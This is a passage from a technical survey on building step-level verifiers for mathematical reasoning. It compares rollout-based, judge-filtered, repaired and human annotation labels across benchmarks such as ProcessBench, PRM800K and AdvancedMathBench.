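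|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 32 | | | |
| 1 | 34 | correct | 1.06 | correct |
| 2 | 30 | correct | 0.88 | correct |
| 3 | 12 | correct | 0.40 | wrong |
| 4 | 10 | correct | 0.83 | correct |
| 5 | 0 | wrong | 0 | wrong |

If the first error is at step 3, the ratio places it correctly, but the hard label places it two steps late because the completion model still recovers from the error 12 times.

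The ratio can also separate steps that no threshold on the count could. A wrong step that cuts the success rate from 60% to 10% has a ratio of 0.17, while a correct step that keeps it at 5% has a ratio of 1. But the ratio is noisy because both parts of it are estimates. If a correct step keeps the true rate at 50%, its measured ratio falls below 0.8 about one time in ten with $K=64$. If it keeps the rate at 5%, that happens about a third of the time, even with $K=128$. A threshold of 1 would mark such steps wrong nearly half the time in either case.

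No matter how many rollouts there are, the ratio can still be misleading if the completion model easily repairs a wrong step, such as treating 481 as prime, or struggles after a valid but laborious one, and only the critic can catch these cases.

### Why the labelling rule made little difference

Zhao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on data from several labelling rules. The average F1 scores on ProcessBench were:

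| A step is correct if | One critique | Eight critiques averaged |
|---|---|---|
| any rollout succeeds (hard label) | 73.2 | 78.5 |
| the success rate falls by at most 0.3 | 74.1 | 80.2 |
| the ratio is at least 0.1 | 73.5 | 78.7 |
| the ratio is at least 0.5 | 73.5 | 78.9 |
| the ratio is at least 0.8 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| the ratio is at least 1.0 | 72.3 | 79.0 |

The best ratio rule beats hard labels by two points. Most of that gain comes from GSM8K's grade-school problems, where F1 rose from 72.9 to 78.7. On OlympiadBench, hard labels were a point better. The comparison in which 0.8 did best also uses the same benchmark as the main results, which probably makes 0.8 look better than it is.

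Two points is a small difference for a rule that can move the first error by several steps, and the filter is the most likely reason. Assuming the filter ran for every rule, as the procedure implies, every remaining label agrees with QwQ-32B's verdict. In the invented solution above, the hard labels place the first error at step 5. If QwQ-32B placed it at step 3, the filter would remove the solution, and the verifier would never be trained on the wrong label. The labelling rule therefore affects which solutions are kept, but not what the verifier learns from them. Losing some solutions does little harm, since the verifier scored 74.5 when trained on half of the data.

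The critiques mattered far more. A model trained on the same 23,000 examples to output only "Yes" or "No" for each step had an F1 of 60.0, against 75.2 for GenPRM with one critique. Averaged over the four parts of ProcessBench, the Yes/No model found the first error in 49.7% of flawed solutions and passed 75.9% of correct ones. GenPRM found the first error in 68.5% and passed 83.8%, so writing critiques reduced both kinds of mistake.

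Rahman and colleagues found the reverse. Their student models that wrote critiques scored a few points below those that gave only verdicts. The starting models may explain the difference. GenPRM began from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was already trained to reason at length and is at a disadvantage if it has to answer in one word. Ding and colleagues report that this model had an F1 of 53.4 on ProcessBench, so it was a fair critic before any of this training.

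The code checks added less than the written analysis. When eight critiques were averaged, a version trained on analysis alone scored 78.8, compared with 80.5 for the full method and 69.6 for code alone. The code checks help catch careless errors in the analysis. In one example from the paper, a solution rewrites $\cos 86^\circ$ as $\sin 2^\circ$ (it should be $\sin 4^\circ$). GenPRM's analysis accepts this step because it wrongly treats 86 as 90 − 2, but the program then compares the two values and prints "False".

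There is also some evidence that the critiques help a model revise its answers. Gemma-3-12b, a Google model, averaged 48.9% on four mathematical benchmarks before revision. After three rounds of revision, it reached 55.4% with GenPRM's critiques, 51.7% with those of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, and 50.8% with its own. The solver received only critiques of steps judged wrong, so part of the gain may come from better verdicts rather than better explanations.

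### What agreement keeps and what it throws away

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team tested consensus filtering on score-only verifiers, which separates its effect on the labels from any effect of written critiques. They took 860,000 solutions with rollout labels and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge each one step by step. They kept a solution only if the two methods agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40%.

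Before filtering, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of label separately, and on human labels for comparison:

| Source of the labels | Average F1 on ProcessBench | First errors found, OlympiadBench | Correct solutions passed, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 40.1 | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Judgments by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 46.5 | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| People (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% |

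On olympiad problems, the verifier trained on rollout labels rejected more than half of the correct solutions. The verifier trained on the judge's labels passed nearly all of them but missed three-quarters of the errors. Requiring the two label sources to agree should help most when, as here, they have opposite biases on correct solutions.

The verifier trained on the filtered set was far better than the one trained on rollout labels, and about as good as the one trained on all the judge's labels. Training took less work because the filter kept only 40% of the examples, but labelling did not, because both methods had to process all 860,000 solutions. On this comparison alone, a developer might as well skip the rollouts and use the judge.

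A larger run gives more reason to keep the rollouts. The team filtered 3 million examples down to 1.5 million and trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier that scored 73.5. The judge, which is ten times as large, scores 61.2 when prompted directly. A verifier that only copied the judge's labels would be unlikely to beat the judge by 12 points, so the rollouts had probably removed many of the judge's mistakes. This is unconfirmed because the team didn't train a verifier on the judge's labels alone at that scale, and the larger set also included solutions from newer models.

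Keeping only the solutions where rollouts and the judge agree does not remove errors that both make. Suppose rollouts misplace the first error in 50 of 100 solutions, close to the rate that Ding and colleagues measured, and the judge misplaces it in 40. If the mistakes are independent, both methods are right on 30 solutions and both are wrong on 20. If they give the same wrong result on a quarter of those 20, the filter keeps 35 solutions, of which 5 (14%) have wrong labels.

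Now suppose the mistakes cluster on the same solutions, so that both methods are wrong on 35 and give the same wrong result on half of those. The filter keeps 62.5 solutions, and 28% of them have wrong labels. A filter may therefore keep more of the data just because the two methods tend to make the same mistakes.

Rollouts nearly always approve solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step, so this is the most predictable error for the judge to share with them. The filter keeps these solutions when the judge misses the fault and drops them when it finds the fault. Dropping them is still better than training on a false approval. On ProcessBench's 521 solutions of this kind, the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on filtered data found the faulty step 53.9% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels.

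Requiring agreement also removes good examples, especially from hard problems. If the critic approves every step of a correct eight-step solution, and noise gives each step an independent one-in-ten chance of a ratio below 0.8, the solution has a $0.9^8\approx 43\%$ chance of surviving. At one in three, the figure for a problem with a 5% success rate, that chance falls to about 4%. Real losses should be smaller, because the success rate usually climbs as a correct solution nears its end. GenPRM's extra rollouts on hard problems reduce the loss further. Requiring agreement also discards examples in which the critic finds a subtle error but the completion model recovers from it.

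Such losses need not ruin the verifier. The Qwen team's passed 85.5% of correct solutions on OlympiadBench.

### StepWiser: rollout labels as a reward

A developer can use the rollout labels as a reward in reinforcement learning instead of filtering critiques. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *STEPWISER*, without a second judge to check the labels.

They first changed what counts as a step. Cutting a solution at blank lines often separates a fragment such as "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" from its equation, leaving nothing in the fragment to judge. They had Llama-3.1-70B divide correct solutions into chunks, each with a single purpose such as setting up an equation or completing a calculation, then fine-tuned the solver to mark such chunks as it writes. This cut the 1.5-billion-parameter solver's solutions from an average of 9.6 steps to 6.0 without reducing accuracy.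 At 16 rollouts per step, it saved about 32 million rollouts. Labelling still took 14 days on eight A100 GPUs for the 7-billion-parameter model.

They compared three labelling rules. The absolute rule is the hard label. The ratio rule is like GenPRM's, with a threshold of 0.7 for the larger model and 0.8 for the smaller. The effective-reward rule follows Setlur and colleagues in adding progress to success:

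$$\hat q_t+\alpha\,(B_t-B_{t-1})>0,\qquad B_t=1-(1-\hat q_t)^4.$$

$B_t$ is the chance that at least one of four attempts from that point succeeds, and $\alpha$ is 0.8 for the larger model. At step 3 of the invented solution, $\hat q$ is 0.19 and $B$ falls from 0.92 to 0.56. This gives $0.19-0.8\times0.36\approx-0.10$, so the step counts as wrong. This rule gives the same labels as the ratio at every step of that solution.

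In training, the verifier read the problem, the earlier chunks and one new chunk. It wrote four critiques, and each earned a reward if its verdict matched the chunk's label. The baseline was a model trained by next-token prediction to output only the verdict. The average F1 scores on ProcessBench were:

| Labelling rule | Verdict only, 1.5B | StepWiser, 1.5B | Verdict only, 7B | StepWiser, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
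| Absolute | 27.2 | 36.1 | 38.9 | 53.8 |
| Effective reward | 29.2 | 34.8 | 39.7 | 61.9 |
| Ratio | 24.1 | 36.2 | 35.7 | 60.5 |

For the 7-billion-parameter StepWiser, the two relative rules beat the absolute rule by 6.7 and 8.1 points, three to four times the gap in GenPRM. This fits the explanation that GenPRM's filter had hidden most of the difference between rules, because StepWiser doesn't filter out bad labels before training the verifier. The choice of rule made almost no difference for the small StepWiser, which may have been too weak a critic to benefit.

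Even the absolute rule gave a better result than RL Tango's 43.9, which came from a verifier of the same size rewarded only for its verdict on the final answer. Noisy step labels seem to be more useful than clean labels for whole solutions, though the two projects differ in other ways.

Xiong and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model offline, on a fixed set of critiques filtered by the ratio labels. It scored 23.1, against 36.2 with reinforcement learning, and slightly below the model trained to give only verdicts. They conclude that offline training stalls early. But GenPRM was also trained offline, and its 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 57.3. GenPRM started from a model that already reasoned at length, used critiques from QwQ-32B, and filtered them by requiring agreement on every step of a solution. StepWiser's filter tested only one verdict on one chunk, which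 a guess gets right half the time. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against StepWiser's offline recipe than against offline training in general, and there is no such comparison for the larger model.

Removing the critique while keeping reinforcement learning lowered the small model's score from 36.2 to 34.3 and the larger model's from 60.5 to 47.9. Critiques helped much more when the model was better at reasoning.

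The reward still does not depend on those reasons. One problem gives the weights of Cindy's schoolbooks, and the solution wrongly assumes that she has two mathematics books and two science books. A later chunk correctly states that the English book weighs 3 pounds. StepWiser correctly approves the chunk, but its critique wrongly lists the two mathematics books and two science books among the facts given in the problem.

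### Balancing the labels

Rollout labels are usually lopsided. With the 1.5-billion-parameter solver, the absolute rule marked 70.2% of chunks correct and the ratio rule 56.5%. So that the verifier could not profit from always answering "correct", Xiong and colleagues discarded chunks from the larger class at random until the two were equal. To measure the effect, they trained the 7-billion-parameter verifier with and without this step. The last two columns are averages over the four parts of ProcessBench:

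| Labels | Balanced? | Average F1 | First errors found | Correct solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | yes | 53.8 | 55.0% | 52.9% |
| Absolute | no | 40.0 | 28.4% | 68.7% |
| Ratio | yes | 60.5 | 58.9% | 62.8% |
| Ratio | no | 47.9 | 35.8% | 72.8% |

Without balancing, the verifier accepted flawed work much more often. The damage is surprisingly large for the ratio labels, if they were as mildly skewed for the larger model as for the small one. Reinforcement learning can magnify a small bias. Once all four critiques of a chunk reach the same verdict, they no longer affect training, so training does little to correct a verifier that has drifted towards "correct". The 7-billion-parameter model was prone to this even on balanced data, and the researchers changed the algorithm to keep its verdicts varied.

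### Repairing labels instead of discarding them

A filter discards every solution on which the two methods disagree. Two other projects try to improve the rollout labels instead, but both tested their methods only on verifiers that output scores without critiques.

SCAN, by Ding and colleagues, is based on the finding that labels are more reliable on problems the completion model usually solves. They sampled 64 or 128 solutions per problem, used the share with right answers as a measure of confidence, $s$, and kept only problems with high confidence. They added solutions with right answers to the training set as wholly correct, without running rollouts, and ran eight rollouts per step on solutions with wrong answers.

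They then softened the labels just before the first step with no successes, since the real error is often a step or two earlier. Within two steps of that point, the label became

$$\hat y_t=\min\!\left(\frac{\hat q_t}{s},\,1\right),$$

and earlier steps kept their hard labels. Suppose the model solves a problem 80% of the time, and the success rates after five steps are 1, 0.875, 0.625, 0.25 and 0. The labels are then 1, 1, 0.78, 0.31 and 0. If the real error is at step 4, the verifier trains towards 0.31 there instead of 1. Dividing by $s$ corrects for the completion model's general ability, which matters when labels from several models go into one dataset.

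On ProcessBench's solutions, the denoising cut the share with a misplaced first error from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The verifier trained on SCAN's 197,000 examples scored 59.1, a reported gain of 39.2 points over the same base model prompted without training. A fairer comparison is with verifiers of similar size trained on ordinary rollout labels, which scored between 27 and 40 in experiments by Ding and colleagues and the Qwen team.

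Xie and colleagues correct the labels in two stages. The first deals with wrong steps that the completion model repairs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct checks whether each successful rollout reached the right answer by correcting a flaw in the step under test. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. For example, if the step claims that 481 is prime, a rollout that factors 481 and reaches the right answer would no longer count as support for the step.

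With the completion model used for their dataset, the correction raised agreement with human labels from 66.5% to 69.3%. The largest improvement among the seven completion models they tried was from 61.0% to 71.0%, with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Because the correction only turns successes into failures, it cannot fix the label of a correct step from which every rollout failed.

The second stage can, by changing labels between rounds of training. The researchers train a verifier, let it score every step, and compare its score $r$ with the current label $y$:

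$$y\leftarrow\begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r-y|>\delta,\\ y & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a correct step has the label 0 and the verifier scores it 0.7, its label becomes 0.7. They then train again on the new labels. They do this three times, with $\delta$ set to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

On ProcessBench, a verifier trained on the plain rollout labels scored 30.4. The first stage raised this to 44.3 and the second to 57.4. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 26.0, 32.4 and 39.0 at the same three points. The verifier's score for wrongly treating 481 as prime fell from 88.9 to 42.6 and then to 35.8. Its score for the correct conversion of 212 from base 3 rose from 40.3 to about 90.

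Relabelling adds no new evidence, so it works only if the verifier is right more often than the labels it overrules. That is plausible when label errors are scattered, because the verifier learns the general pattern rather than each exception. A consistent error becomes part of the pattern, and relabelling can then overwrite the few labels that contradict it. Xie and colleagues justify the method by saying that little noise remains after the first stage, which is hard to reconcile with 69.3% agreement. The gains on ProcessBench are still real, because people labelled that test.

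Both repaired datasets leave the same weakness on olympiad problems:

| Score-only verifier, 7B | First errors found, OlympiadBench | Correct solutions passed, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 197,000 examples | 44.2% | 47.8% |
| Reflection check and relabelling | 35.8% | 60.5% |
| Human labels | 35.7% | 87.3% |
| Rollouts filtered by a judge (Qwen team) | 55.7% | 85.5% |

Verifiers trained on the repaired labels find errors as well as those trained on human labels, but they reject far more correct solutions. SCAN's training set leaves out problems that its completion model rarely solves, so its verifier sees few correct solutions that look difficult. In the other method, the first stage addresses only false approvals, and relabelling seems to undo only some of the false rejections. A lenient judge helps here because it usually approves correct solutions that rollouts mark as wrong,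 and the disagreement removes the bad labels.

The two approaches can be combined. Ding and colleagues filtered 100,000 examples by agreement with QwQ-32B, and the verifier scored 52.5 with ordinary rollout labels and 60.8 with SCAN's. Better rollout labels therefore still helped after filtering, and they helped more than in GenPRM. A score-only verifier learns only from the labels, while GenPRM also learned from QwQ-32B's explanations.

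Using repaired labels to select critiques would take some adaptation. A critique ends in "correct" or "incorrect", so the developer has to convert a label such as 0.31 to one of these verdicts or drop the step. Iterative relabelling would also take more work, because every step whose verdict changed between rounds would need a new critique.

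## Labels and critiques from human annotators

Researchers judged each method of repairing rollout labels by how well the repaired labels agreed with human labels, because a person can read a step and decide whether it is right. But people are the slowest and most expensive source of labels, so a developer has to choose carefully what to ask them for.

### What to ask for

| Task | Work for the annotator | What a verifier can learn |
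|---|---|---|
| Score the whole solution | Read until sure of the verdict | Whether to accept the solution |
| Mark the first error | About the same | Where the solution goes wrong |
| Label every step | Also judge steps that build on a mistake | Which steps to accept, including later ones |
| Write a critique | Also explain the fault in words | What a good reason looks like |
| Rate a model's critique | Check both the solution and the critique | Which reasons are sound |

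Marking the first error is usually a better use of an annotator's time than scoring the whole solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that, without an easily checked answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake. An annotator who gives only a verdict has therefore already done most of the work of locating the error. Scoring whole solutions makes more sense when partial credit matters, as when experts scored proofs for DeepSeekMath-V2.

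Annotators can label every step of a solution by marking only its first mistake. In an early project, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), annotators read model-written solutions to GSM8K problems beside a reference solution and marked the first "major mistake", meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mark counted as "correct", and the marked step and all later ones counted as "incorrect". After removing about 20% of the data, the researchers had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions, or about six per solution.

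### PRM800K

Several verifiers described so far, including ThinkPRM and DeepCritic, depend on PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues built at OpenAI. Its problems come from MATH, and one model based on GPT-4 wrote all the solutions. The full release has 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. Excluding the quality checks and the steps that annotators couldn't finish leaves about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

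Annotators labelled each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step meets the same criteria and also makes progress towards the solution. All other steps are negative.

Annotators had to mark a step negative if they needed pencil and paper to check it, even if it turned out to be right, so a negative label doesn't always mean the step is false. This is a sensible standard for teaching a model to write clearly, but it can cause trouble when a developer uses the labels to select critiques. A critic that is looking for mathematical errors will approve a correct but badly explained step, and the filter will discard its critique because it contradicts the label. The filter may instead keep critiques that report nonexistent errors.

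Developers have to decide how to treat steps that annotators labeled neutral. Yang and colleagues counted them as correct for DeepCritic, and Lightman and colleagues got their best results by doing the same.

One record in the dataset shows how the labelling went. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The solution's first two steps state the goal and propose factoring both numbers, and the annotator marked both neutral. The third step claims that

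$$200{,}000 = 2^5\cdot 10^4 = 2^9\cdot 5^4,$$

which is negative, since the product is really 320,000. The annotator stopped there, so the later steps have no labels. The last of them takes the smaller power of each prime and answers 320,000, which follows correctly from the false factorisation. (The right answer is 40,000.)

The annotator spent 4 minutes and 38 seconds on this record, including time rating some alternative steps. At that rate, the 75,000 solutions would have taken about 5,800 hours. A single record is a poor basis for an estimate, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

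### Choosing solutions for annotators to read

Lightman and colleagues first had annotators rate several possible next steps at each point in a solution. Many of these steps were repetitive, and annotators spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. This phase produced only about 5% of the labels.

For the rest, the model wrote complete solutions in advance, and the researchers chose which ones to show. In each of ten rounds, their current score-only verifier ranked new solutions, and annotators saw the highest-scoring of those with a wrong final answer. The verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so a label would correct a known weakness. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new labels.

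They estimated that choosing solutions in a similar way made labels 2.6 times as useful as choosing at random. Human labels were too expensive for this experiment, so they used their large verifier instead of annotators to label data for much smaller score-only verifiers. Retraining the model that selected the solutions, as they had done with the real annotators, gave no further benefit in the simulation and made training unstable.

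The selection also meant that annotators rarely saw a solution that reached the right answer through a faulty step. Only 14.2% of the solutions end in the right answer. This may partly explain why the Qwen team's score-only verifier, trained on PRM800K, missed the faulty step in most such solutions in ProcessBench.

### The quality of the labels

To join the main phase, annotators had to label 30 test solutions and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. The researchers had already marked the steps in these solutions that could reasonably count as wrong. Each later round mixed 10 to 20 more of these test problems into the ordinary work. The researchers removed annotators whose quality fell too far and used common mistakes to improve the training material for annotators.

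There doesn't seem to be a systematic audit of the finished labels. *VersaPRM* (2025) puts PRM800K's accuracy at around 80%, citing only an online discussion of the dataset. The figure appears to refer to whole solutions, since the paper compares it with an estimate that 75% of its own machine-labelled solutions are correct. If so, the individual labels could still be quite accurate. PRM800K has about 11 labels per solution, and if each had a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 80% of solutions ($0.98^{11}$) would have no label errors.

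Even a low rate of labeling errors may matter. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) flipped some of PRM800K's labels at random and found that score-only verifiers were highly sensitive to the noise.

### Critiques written by people

PRM800K contains no explanation of why a step is wrong, so a model has to write the critiques. For an earlier OpenAI paper, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022), human annotators wrote critiques of short summaries, and a language model learned to imitate these critiques. The model's critiques helped other people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

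When people criticise ordinary model output, nobody knows how many flaws it contains, so a critique that misses one can look complete. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues addressed this problem in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that reviews computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers then knew at least one fault in every such sample and could check whether a critique mentioned it. People also compared critiques with one another, and their ratings supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

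The trained critics found many real bugs, but they also reported problems that did not exist. Knowing about an inserted bug doesn't help identify these false reports, because the code may also contain bugs that nobody inserted, so someone still has to check each additional complaint. Inserted bugs may also differ from the mistakes a model makes by itself, so a critic can become better at finding inserted bugs than ordinary errors.

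Zheng and colleagues cite both projects as evidence that models can learn to write informative critiques and improve at it as they become more capable. In most later projects on mathematics, people supply the labels and models write the critiques, which makes each critique much cheaper.

### How often annotators disagree

Finding the first error in a solution is hard even for specialists. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, who had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth joined until three gave the same answer. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution.

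They discarded about 30% of solutions overall. Among those they kept, the first three annotators all agreed this often:

| Problem set | Solutions with an error | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The first three annotators agreed on 66% of the 3,400 solutions, and on only about 46% when the discarded solutions are included.

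Some of the disagreement about flawed solutions is less serious than it looks. Three annotators can agree that a solution is wrong but mark neighbouring steps as the place where it fails, whereas annotators who think a solution is correct all give it the same label. Zheng and colleagues had reduced one cause of such disagreement by having a language model divide every solution into steps of similar size.

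Disagreement among annotators varies with the material and the rules for settling it. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which covers scientific and logical reasoning, used three annotators per solution, most of whom had bachelor's degrees. Solutions they disagreed on went through another round of cross-checking, and the project discarded only about 15% of its data.

Discarding solutions that annotators disagree about makes the remaining labels more reliable, which a test set requires. But in training data, it leaves the verifier with fewer examples of subtle errors and borderline steps. Using a single annotator's label for these solutions isn't a good substitute, since it may reflect little more than that person's taste.

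### Expert annotation of proofs

First-error labels work less well for proofs than for calculations. Suppose a proof has a notation slip in step 2 and an invalid deduction in step 7. A first-error label marks only step 2, so a verifier trained on it learns to reject the proof for a trivial reason and learns nothing about the invalid deduction.

Experts with PhD-level training annotated *AdvancedMathBench*, reading each proof to the end. They separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones that a small correction would fix. Each annotation contains a written analysis, the first fatal error, the positions of any recoverable errors, and suggested corrections. The test set has 888 of these proofs, at undergraduate and doctoral qualifying-exam level. Additional annotated proofs for training bring the total to about 2,000.

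The researchers chose the proofs by having Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model, judge each one several times. They dropped proofs that seemed trivial to judge, so experts mostly saw those on which the model's verdicts varied. This saves experts from reading obvious cases, but it can miss the model's worst blind spots, because a flawed proof that the model accepts every time looks easy and may never reach an expert. The selection for PRM800K was designed to favour confident mistakes of this kind, but it relied on an answer key, which a proof doesn't have.

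The verifier started from the same 35-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, adding one component at a time, and tested each version on 94 held-out proofs. The scores below cover only the verdict, and F1 is again the harmonic mean of the two accuracies.

| Version | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
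| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With extra expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Accepting only if all eight passes accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

The experts' written analyses made it possible to reward the verifier for its reasons. Another language model compared each critique with the expert's analysis and gave more reward for closer agreement. This raised the verifier's rejection rate for flawed proofs by about five points without lowering its acceptance rate for correct ones.

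Adding more expert annotations then worsened the overall score. The added proofs were difficult and mostly flawed, so the verifier rejected too many proofs and accepted only 56.8% of correct ones. To restore the balance, the researchers had the models that wrote the flawed proofs repair them using the experts' suggested corrections. Strong models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, checked the repaired proofs, and about 1,200 entered the training set as correct examples.

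This brought the largest gain in the table, which suggests that an expert's correction can be more useful than a label, since it turns one flawed proof into a pair with and without the error. Some of the repaired proofs are probably still wrong, because GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each accepted more than a quarter of the flawed proofs in the benchmark's full test set. But experts had labelled the held-out proofs, so the improvement isn't just agreement with those two models. The small test size is a bigger source of uncertainty, because judging a few proofs differently would move any of these figures by several points.

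### Mistakes that agreement doesn't remove

Requiring several annotators to agree works well against careless mistakes. It works badly against a persuasive argument that fools most readers. Take a flawed solution under ProcessBench's rule, and let each annotator miss the flaw with probability $q$, independently of the others. If everyone who finds it names the same step, the solution gets the label "correct" with probability

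$$q^3\left[1+3(1-q)+6(1-q)^2\right],$$

where the three terms in the bracket cover a third miss on the third, fourth or fifth vote. At $q=0.3$ this is 16%, so the rule removes about half of the individual mistakes. At $q=0.6$ it is 68%, which is worse than asking one person.

ProcessBench offers a partial check on how often annotators overlook errors. In under 1% of cases, the annotators agreed that a solution was correct although its final answer was wrong. The researchers discarded these cases, most of which were olympiad-level problems. Some may have had a faulty answer key rather than an overlooked error. This check cannot detect overlooked errors in solutions that still reach the right answer, so those errors stay in the data.

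Long solutions are harder to label correctly. If an annotator has a 2% chance of overlooking the problem at each of 30 doubtful points, the chance of overlooking at least one is about 45%. Selecting the wrong solutions that a verifier scores highest probably raises the risk further, because some of the errors a model misses are also hard for people to spot.

Annotators can also disagree because their standards differ. Consider a true step that skips a routine justification:

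- In ProcessBench, missing a necessary justification counts as an error, so the step may become the first error.
- In PRM800K, the step is negative if the annotator can't verify it easily.
- In AdvancedMathBench, it is a recoverable error, and the proof can still be valid.

A developer who mixes these datasets trains the verifier on contradictory judgments. The same conflict affects how strict a verifier appears in tests. On AdvancedMathBench's proofs, 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 false rejections came from excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a real gap. A reader with stricter standards might defend some of those rejections.

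The rules can also determine which step annotators mark as wrong. The guidance for PRM800K's annotators includes a solution to $x^2+x=0$ that rewrites the equation as $x(x+1)=0$, says that one can divide by $x$ if $x$ is not 0, and answers $x=-1$. The division is acceptable because of the condition, so the error is in the final answer, which omits $x=0$. Another annotator could reasonably mark the earlier step as wrong for dropping a case. A critique that did so would explain the mistake well but fail a filter that compares step numbers.

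Some problems are too hard for the available annotators. ProcessBench's mathematicians hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve an olympiad problem, which made their work slower and less accurate, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Lightman and colleagues had given PRM800K's annotators only the final answer, since a reference solution might bias them towards one method. On harder problems, annotators need the reference more, but they also find it harder to recognise a valid solution that uses another method. If no reference exists, as on an open research question, the annotator has to do the mathematics from scratch.

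Finding suitable annotators can cost even more outside mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* notes that annotating long solutions is more expensive in law and medicine, so developers often use model-written labels in those fields.

### Letting a model help

A model's critique can direct an annotator to a suspicious step or reduce the number of solutions that people need to read. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, uses models for the latter purpose. Two language models label every solution, and the amount of human work depends on how far they disagree:

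1. If they agree closely, people check only a sample.
2. If they disagree a little, two people label the solution independently, and a third settles any dispute.
3. If they disagree a lot, people review and correct the labels.

Two people independently checked the sample of 200 solutions from the first group and agreed on the position of errors more than 95% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that agreement between the models is reliable. However, the figure measures agreement between the two people, so it shows that these solutions are easy to label consistently, but not how often the models' labels were right.

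When annotators see the model's judgment before making their own, they may adopt its mistakes. If a critique confidently approves a flawed step, they may stop looking for errors, and if it describes a flaw that isn't there, they may reject sound work. McAleese and colleagues warned that CriticGPT's invented bugs could mislead people into errors they would otherwise have avoided. However, teams of people and critic models reported fewer invented bugs than the models alone, so the reviewers were catching some of them.

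When annotators get the same help, their mistakes also become less independent. In the earlier calculation, if a misleading critique raises each annotator's chance of missing a flaw from 30% to 60%, the chance of a false label rises from 16% to 68%. The label then looks trustworthy because several people agreed on it.

Annotators can reduce this risk by recording their own judgment before they open the critique, although they then save less time. A developer can also measure the problem with hidden test items like those in PRM800K, by attaching a critique known to be wrong to each item and counting how many annotators follow it.

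### Human labels against rollout labels

DeepCritic compares human and rollout labels fairly directly for a verifier that writes critiques. Yang and colleagues first trained a model on the seed critiques, then ran reinforcement learning from it twice, once with 40,700 human-labelled solutions from PRM800K and once with 14,200 rollout-labelled solutions. Both runs rewarded only the verdict.

Their rollout rule was stricter than the usual one. For a solution with a wrong answer, all rollouts from the supposed first error and from every later step had to fail, and more than half of the rollouts from each earlier step had to succeed. The researchers discarded wrong-answer solutions in which no step met both conditions. A solution with a right answer counted as correct only if more than half of the rollouts from each intermediate step succeeded.

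The first two columns below are averages over the four parts of ProcessBench, and the last covers two further test sets as well:

| Training after the seed critiques | First errors found | Correct solutions passed | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 83.1% | 54.1 |
| Rollout labels | 52.4% | 76.1% | 63.5 |
| Human labels | 56.4% | 80.6% | 67.1 |

Both runs made the verifier much better at finding errors but somewhat more likely to reject correct work. The share of correct solutions it passed fell by seven points with the rollout labels and by two and a half with the human labels. The strict rule may be partly responsible for the larger drop because, like SCAN's filter, it leaves out correct solutions to problems that the completion model seldom solves.

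The comparison has several weaknesses. The human-labelled set is almost three times as large, and its solutions came from a much stronger model. It may also include some of the test problems, because PRM800K contains 4,500 of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set, from which ProcessBench takes its MATH questions. The advantage of human labels was largest on those questions, at 7.0 points, and averaged 2.6 points on the four test sets from other sources.

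Yang and colleagues used PRM800K's human labels to select the seed critiques for both runs, so the rollout run also depended on human labels. Zhang and colleagues found a much wider gap between human and rollout labels among score-only verifiers that did not share such a starting point.

Human step labels aren't essential for training a good critique-writing verifier. GenPRM, whose training critiques had to agree with rollout labels, scored 75.2 on ProcessBench, while the best version of DeepCritic, which was trained with human step labels, averaged about 66. Much of that difference probably comes from GenPRM's stronger starting model.

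## Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

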